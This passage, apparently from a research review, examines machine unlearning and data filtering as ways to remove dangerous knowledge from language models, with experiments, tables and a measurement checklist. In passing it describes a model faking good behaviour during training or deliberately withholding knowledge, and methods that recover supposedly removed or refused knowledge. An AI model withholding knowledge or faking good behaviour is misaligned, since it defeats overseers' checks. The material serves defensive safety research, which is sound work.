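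Overlap may explain the remaining three quarters, or the retain data may still have been inadequate. Either way, the remedy works because examples near the target are more vulnerable, so its success fits the entanglement explanation. In the six-model experiment, the retain data was the same for every model, so it can't account for the differences between them.

Kim and colleagues traced damage to facts in the forget set that the model had never known. This suggests an alternative to the idea that removing more knowledge does more harm, because the model didn't have those facts to lose. The finding is less at odds with entanglement, since the harmful updates overlapped with the updates for retained facts.

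### When retained facts restore the target

Logical dependence increases how much a developer must remove. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur is the father of both, or that Molly is the mother of both. Blocking both inferences requires removing at least one of each parent's links to the two children.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 Harry Potter facts in two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. They searched for chains of facts that supported each target, then compared three forget sets. The smallest contained only the targets, and the largest added every supporting fact they found. The third added a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain they found. Facts the model is more sure of weigh more.

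The table gives results for NPO with a retain term. "Support broken" measures how far unlearning lowered the model's confidence in the weakest fact of each chain, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete break. "Nearby answers kept" is the share of nearby facts, excluding the supporting ones, for which the model's answer did not change.

| Model | Forget set | Support broken | Nearby answers kept | MMLU |
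|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.820 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.762 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.758 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.748 |

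Removing all the supporting facts severely damaged related knowledge but barely changed MMLU scores. The minimum cut avoided most of that damage, though in Gemma it also left much of the support intact. These figures understate the total damage because they don't count the loss of the supporting facts themselves, such as who Ron's father is, which a developer might have wanted the model to keep.

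Removing only the targets also removed a large part of the supporting facts, even though none of them were in the forget set. Some apparently thorough forgetting may therefore be collateral damage. A more selective algorithm would leave more of the supporting facts in place, so the developer would have to enlarge the forget set.

### Why entanglement alone does not predict acceleration

Let $e_i$ be the damage to retained knowledge from removing item $i$. Ignoring interactions between removals, the total after $n$ items is

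$$c(n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

If every item overlaps equally with retained knowledge, each $e_i$ equals $e$ and the total is $en$, so damage is proportional to the number of items. In a model with four times as much entanglement, damage grows four times as fast but still linearly.

Sondej and Yang make a similar calculation. If removing one fact harms an unrelated fact 8% as much as the target, then 100 independent removals would add up to 800%. They expect the real figure to be lower because the effects would not be independent. Even the pessimistic sum grows only in proportion to the number of removals.

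To explain why damage accelerates, we need a further premise, the simplest being that each added item is closer to retained knowledge than the one before. In the invented example below, removing all 100 items always does the same total damage, but the developer removes them in different orders. In the last two columns, the damage per item takes evenly spaced values from 0.002 to 0.2.

| Items removed | Equal overlap | Most distant items first | Closest items first |
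|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Damage accelerates if the developer removes the most distant items first and slows down if they remove the closest first. Removing all 100 items does the same damage in every column, so an experiment that removes them all can't be used to distinguish between the columns. Wybitul and colleagues' experiment has this limitation because they always targeted all of biology.

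Removing more hazardous knowledge plausibly means removing more knowledge that harmless subjects also use. A developer would probably begin with specialist facts about dangerous pathogens, then add general virology and perhaps basic microbiology, which many harmless subjects use. Deep unlearning expands in a similar way, choosing additional facts to remove because they connect to others. The large losses in Gemma fit this explanation, but Wang and colleagues did not add the supporting facts gradually, so it is unclear whether the damage per fact increased.

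Damage can also accelerate when every target overlaps equally with retained knowledge, if many removals push a retained fact in the same direction, as in the aligned case of the interference formula. But heavy overlap among the targets may reduce the damage from later removals, as the coreset experiments on biology suggest. Tests therefore need to measure overlap among the targets separately from their overlap with retained knowledge.

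### Crossing entanglement with the amount removed

A direct test would vary entanglement and the size of the target in the same experiment. Researchers could take the six models from Wybitul and colleagues and remove knowledge of a tenth, a quarter, half and then all of the biology articles, starting from the original model each time. Each removal would have to raise loss on the targeted articles by the same amount. The researchers would measure damage on the same unrelated subjects each time, and separately on the biology they had not targeted.

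The tests would also need two ways of choosing which articles to remove. Random samples of increasing size would raise the amount removed while keeping the average distance from other subjects the same. Starting with specialist articles and moving towards those closer to other subjects would test whether damage accelerates as the target approaches retained knowledge.

If collateral damage in the entangled model stays near 4 times that in the separated model, whatever the amount of biology removed, entanglement multiplies the damage without changing the shape of the curve. If the ratio rises from 1.3 when a tenth of biology is removed to 4 when all of it is, entanglement also contributes to damage growing faster as more is removed. The existing result fits both patterns.

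Wang and colleagues come closest to such a test. They removed 50, 100 and 200 target facts from Qwen3.5-27B, along with a minimum cut for each. Removal became less effective as the target grew, with the average score for broken support falling from 0.99 at 50 facts to 0.92 at 100 and 0.73 at 200. But they had ranked the facts by how many supporting chains each had, so the larger sets added less connected facts. They suggest that their search may have missed more of the chains for those facts. Because size and connectedness changed together, the result can't separate their effects.

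*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a study of image generators, derives a trade-off between making a removal hard to reverse and preserving other concepts. The severity of the trade-off depends on an entanglement coefficient. The experiments compare target concepts with different estimated coefficients, which tests how entanglement affects the removal of one concept, but not how the damage adds up over many removals.

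The invented people from Wu and colleagues would allow a test with language models that needs fewer resources. Researchers could remove 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 of the 862 facts from models trained on the facts separately, in woven paragraphs, or in paragraphs with one sentence per fact. Because the facts would be identical in every version, any difference in the shape of the curves would have to come from how the model learned them. Researchers could then measure the overlap between activations and between weight updates in each model to see which kind of entanglement best predicts the damage.

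## What the evidence implies for removing dangerous capabilities

The main argument against removing dangerous capabilities combines three claims:

1. Models build dangerous capabilities out of harmless knowledge.
2. Removing such a capability therefore means removing much of that knowledge.
3. The more knowledge a developer removes, the more the rest of the model suffers.

If all three claims are true, a developer has to choose between a dangerous model and a badly damaged one. Each is partly true, and the strength of the argument depends on what the developer wants to remove.

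### Harmless knowledge as raw material

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, often a single fact or pattern, from a capability, which combines many pieces of knowledge from different fields. Writing secure software requires understanding how attacks work, and organic chemistry is as useful for making poisons as for medicines. A model can therefore acquire a dangerous capability even if no single training document teaches it.

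A model may not be able to reconstruct dangerous knowledge by reasoning from harmless knowledge, because much of practical chemistry and biology consists of results that somebody had to find in a laboratory, such as the temperature at which a process stops working. If the dangerous part of a field is mostly made up of such results, it could be a small cluster that a developer can remove without much effect on the rest. It is unclear where knowledge of bioweapons falls between the world of Harry Potter, which nothing in physics depends on, and basic physics, which many other subjects depend on. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained support the view that removal can work, because they showed little knowledge of hazardous biology and did well on general tests. But those tests mostly measured recall, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too weak to reconstruct much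 anyway.

This reply becomes less convincing as models get better at reasoning and searching for information. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model with a search tool would add little, because its user could search without the model. O'Brien had changed his mind by the fall of 2026. AI agents running his experiments helped him enormously, even though he already knew how to program. An attacker who can find all the right papers might benefit in the same way.

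### How much knowledge has to go

Suppose facts A and B together imply a dangerous fact C. A developer who removes only C leaves a model that can still infer C from A and B. To prevent this, the developer can remove A or B, weaken the model's reasoning in general, or block this one inference. Blocking one inference would probably be fragile, because the model would have to learn an exception to a rule that it uses everywhere else. Removing everything that could contribute to C would probably remove too much. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of removing all high-school chemistry.

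A developer doesn't have to remove every fact that supports C, though, because breaking each route to C in one place is enough. Suppose there are ten routes of five facts each, with no facts in common. Removing every fact takes 50 deletions, but breaking every route takes only ten. If all the routes shared one fact, deleting that fact would be enough. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to Harry Potter facts, and their minimum cut did much less damage than removing all the supporting facts. But the routes are hard to find. Their search probably missed some even for a series of novels, and nobody could list every way to derive a result in chemistry.

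Incomplete removal can still help a developer who runs the model on its own servers. A model that has to look up or work out the missing steps is more likely to do so in writing, where a monitoring system can detect it. This doesn't help once the weights are public, since an attacker can run the model without monitoring.

### More removal, more damage

The claim that damage grows with the amount removed has the least support when the amount is measured in facts. UltraEdit made two million edits with a nearly constant success rate, and DareU did no more damage removing 800 examples than removing 200.

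The claim is much stronger when it is about the breadth of the knowledge removed. When Shilov and colleagues widened their Wikipedia filter from biology to three neighbouring subjects, the model became much worse at those three. A more precise algorithm couldn't have prevented this loss, because the developer had chosen to remove those subjects. The pessimistic argument therefore holds if the dangerous capability depends on a wide range of knowledge that harmless users also want, even if the damage doesn't accelerate or spread to distant subjects.

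### A short list of critical facts

According to Barez and colleagues, identifiable training examples are the easiest thing to remove and capabilities are the hardest, because a capability is difficult to trace to particular texts. A list of critical facts is near the easy end. The removed fraction is then measured in facts, and even 10,000 facts would be about 0.003% of what an 8-billion-parameter model could hold. The experiments that count edits or enlarge the forget set are therefore the most relevant, and they suggest that the length of the list is not the main obstacle.

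Writing the list is a bigger obstacle for the developer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, removing five facts about an author did not remove the other facts about that author, so anything missing from the list may survive. The list itself would also be dangerous. Li and colleagues withheld 122 of their biology questions for that reason.

The developer also has to show that the facts are gone from the weights. One good test is to retrain the model on half of the removed facts and test it on the other half, as Guo and colleagues did with athletes' sports. The facts must not follow from one another, or learning one half would help with the other even if both had been removed. The test also works on a model that deliberately withholds facts still stored in its weights, because fine-tuning trains it to answer correctly. Barez and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger (2024) among the studies in which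 supposedly unlearned capabilities resurfaced.

Removal that passed the test would be very valuable, because a model without dangerous knowledge can't reveal it under any prompt. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place for anyone who finds the right prompt. Removal could also limit what a misaligned model can do on its own initiative. Barez and colleagues suggest removing some of a model's knowledge about its own situation, which it might otherwise use to exploit reviewers' biases or fake good behaviour during training. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage.

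The dual-use argument is weak for targets such as the details of how a particular company monitors its models, because few users need those details and a model would struggle to deduce them from general knowledge. A much more capable model could deduce more of them, so the benefit of removing them may be temporary.

### A whole field such as virology

When the target is a whole field, the relevant measure of the removed fraction is how much subject matter is removed. The most useful evidence comes from the WMDP removals, the ripple curves and the models trained without a domain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. This may be because a classifier can recognise text about viruses more easily than text that teaches a tendency such as dishonesty.

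In their filtering experiment, Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds for discarding text about weapons and found that an overly strict filter mainly hurt benign chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That drop is a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which was only 8.7 points before filtering. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that leading models typically score between 40% and 90% on hazardous-knowledge tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that know the subject well.

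Removing a model's knowledge of a field also takes it away from people who would use it well, such as vaccine researchers, and may make the model less cautious. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. Similarly, a model without knowledge of virology could treat a dangerous biology request as routine.

Offering different versions to different users would avoid part of this loss. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method developed with the research company AE Studio that stores knowledge of each dangerous domain in its own removable module. With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run produces 16 versions of the model, and a vetted laboratory could receive a version that includes virology. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters,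 GRAM matched data filtering at every size. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed practical tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### A multi-step skill such as attacking computer systems

Skills are harder to count than facts. Breaking into a computer system, for example, involves finding a flaw, working out how to trigger it, and writing a program that uses it to take control, all of which draw on ordinary programming. The relevant quantities are therefore removal depth and the share of the model's components that the developer changes, rather than the number of facts removed. The best evidence comes from the ablation studies and from Proud and Fram's attempts to remove Perl, where performance could collapse within a few training steps.

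A single overall score is not enough to measure depth. When the US standards agency NIST evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it recorded the number of tasks on which the model reached each milestone in developing an attack. Results like these could show whether a removal had disabled one step or weakened all of them.

Kimi K3's training may also have separated attack skills from programming by accident. The model had strong general scores but was far behind leading US models at developing attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose safety classifiers block advanced requests about attacks. If so, the training data would have contained plenty of programming and few attacks. US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training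 on Claude's answers, but this explanation for the gap remains a hypothesis. The separation was far from complete, since NIST found that Kimi K3 outperformed the open-weight model that had been the most capable at cyber tasks in June 2026.

Moonshot later tried to separate the two deliberately by removing cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the tasks on which the model practises by trial and error. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. The failure rate doubled, but the model still outperformed its predecessor. O'Brien considers the results weak. The measures would hinder an attacker even less if the attacker could make several attempts.

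### Breaking the links between steps

Proud and Fram suggest targeting such skills more selectively, by disrupting the transitions between the steps of a dangerous workflow and leaving the individual steps intact. A model could still explain each step to a student or a security engineer but would struggle to carry out the whole sequence. They have not tested the idea.

Targeted removal is attractive because greatly weakening one step of an attack can reduce the model's overall success more than slightly weakening every step. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model completes each one 95% of the time, so it succeeds at the whole attack about 60% of the time. Lowering the success rate of every step to 85% reduces this to about 20%. Lowering just one step to 10% reduces it to about 6% and leaves the other nine unchanged.

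The advantage depends on the attacker being unable to repair the weak step. If the attacker can retry freely and easily recognise success, 20 attempts at a step with a 10% success rate will produce at least one success 88% of the time. Software often gives immediate feedback, whereas a failed biology experiment can waste weeks. Breaking links may therefore work better against biological threats than against cyberattacks. An attacker could also get the missing step from another model or a human expert.

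### Why unlearning cannot yet support an open-weight safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, conclude that unlearning after training cannot carry such a case for an open-weight model on its own today. They require an edited model $\theta$ to meet two conditions:

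$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a,\,f}\; M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau$$

The left-hand condition limits how much the retained abilities can decline relative to the original model $\theta_0$. The right-hand condition limits the target score $M_f$ under the most successful combination of attack $a$ and question format $f$ within a given attack budget. "Cast" means converting the weights to the numerical precision of the released model. Averaging over formats would not be enough, because an attacker can choose the format that works.

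None of the tested methods both stayed within the damage limits and kept the capability from being easily retrained. The clean single-layer removals of Perl stayed within the limits, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in every case.

Refusal was no more reliable as a sign of removal. Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test. They then used a much smaller model to generate possible answers and asked the refusing models whether each one was correct. When the right answer was among them, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, so training had not removed the knowledge. Over all 159 questions, this procedure found the right answer 83.7% of the time, no better than the 85.2% from the smaller model's most common answers. An attacker would have gained nothing over using the smaller model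 alone, although the result could be different for facts that small models lack.

These experiments used harmless stand-ins and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they cannot rule out a better method. Proud and Fram also note that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model. The realistic aim is to make recovery require a lot of computing power.

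Filtering does better by that standard, which is why some researchers prefer to act before training. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stephen Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, describes the goal as models that are safe when released and resist harmful tampering. A more ambitious version would keep only what a model needs for its job. That could eliminate dangers nobody had thought to list, and it may suit a narrow product such as a customer-service assistant, but it would remove most of what makes a general assistant useful.

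### What laboratories do now

Developers who keep their weights private rely mainly on controlling access to dangerous knowledge. Anthropic says companies today do this with refusal training and with classifiers, separate systems that screen requests and answers. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argues that its deployment safeguards meet its own standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It has published experiments on filtering and removable modules, but has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

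Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories include some data filtering in their safety work. This filtering is often basic. Beam's developers, for example, removed sexual content and sensitive personal data before training, then relied on safety training, and they leave filters for individual harms to future models (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

Moonshot went further with its cybersecurity filter and had more reason to, because it planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In its announcement, the company presented the reduced hacking ability as a response to the risks of open weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). O'Brien thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

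Unlearning has little visible role in this work. The safety work on Beam consisted of filtering and safety training, and Proud and Fram's tests at Reflection were research on public models. But outsiders may not see everything. Stella Biderman, another *Deep Ignorance* researcher, told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid revealing details of how they train their models.

### What to measure before claiming removal

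A developer who claims to have removed a dangerous capability should be able to report the following:

1. The retain–forget trade-off for several sizes of target, each removed from the original model to the same depth. The report should give both the number of items and the range of subjects they cover.
2. Separate scores for neighbouring subjects, from the closest to the most distant. These tests need enough questions. A score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points on a test with 100 questions and 1 point on a test with 1,600, so a small test can miss a real loss.
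3. Target scores in several question formats, including open questions, multiple choice, yes-or-no questions and paraphrases. The highest score matters most.
4. Tests of more than recall. Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier covered factual knowledge, understanding of procedures and planning, and it added studies of how much the model helped people.
5. The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the capability, compared with a model that never learned it. The developer should also test the model with relevant documents in the prompt.
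6. Results for the exact version that users will run. Models often train with 32-bit numbers and are released with 16-bit ones, which can erase changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In some of Proud and Fram's runs, the drop in the probability of correct Perl programs was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copy than in the model during training. They also cite earlier work in which compressing a model to 4 bits restored unlearned information.
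7. The limits on damage and remaining capability, fixed before the tests begin. Otherwise a developer can search through saved versions of the model for one that happens to pass.
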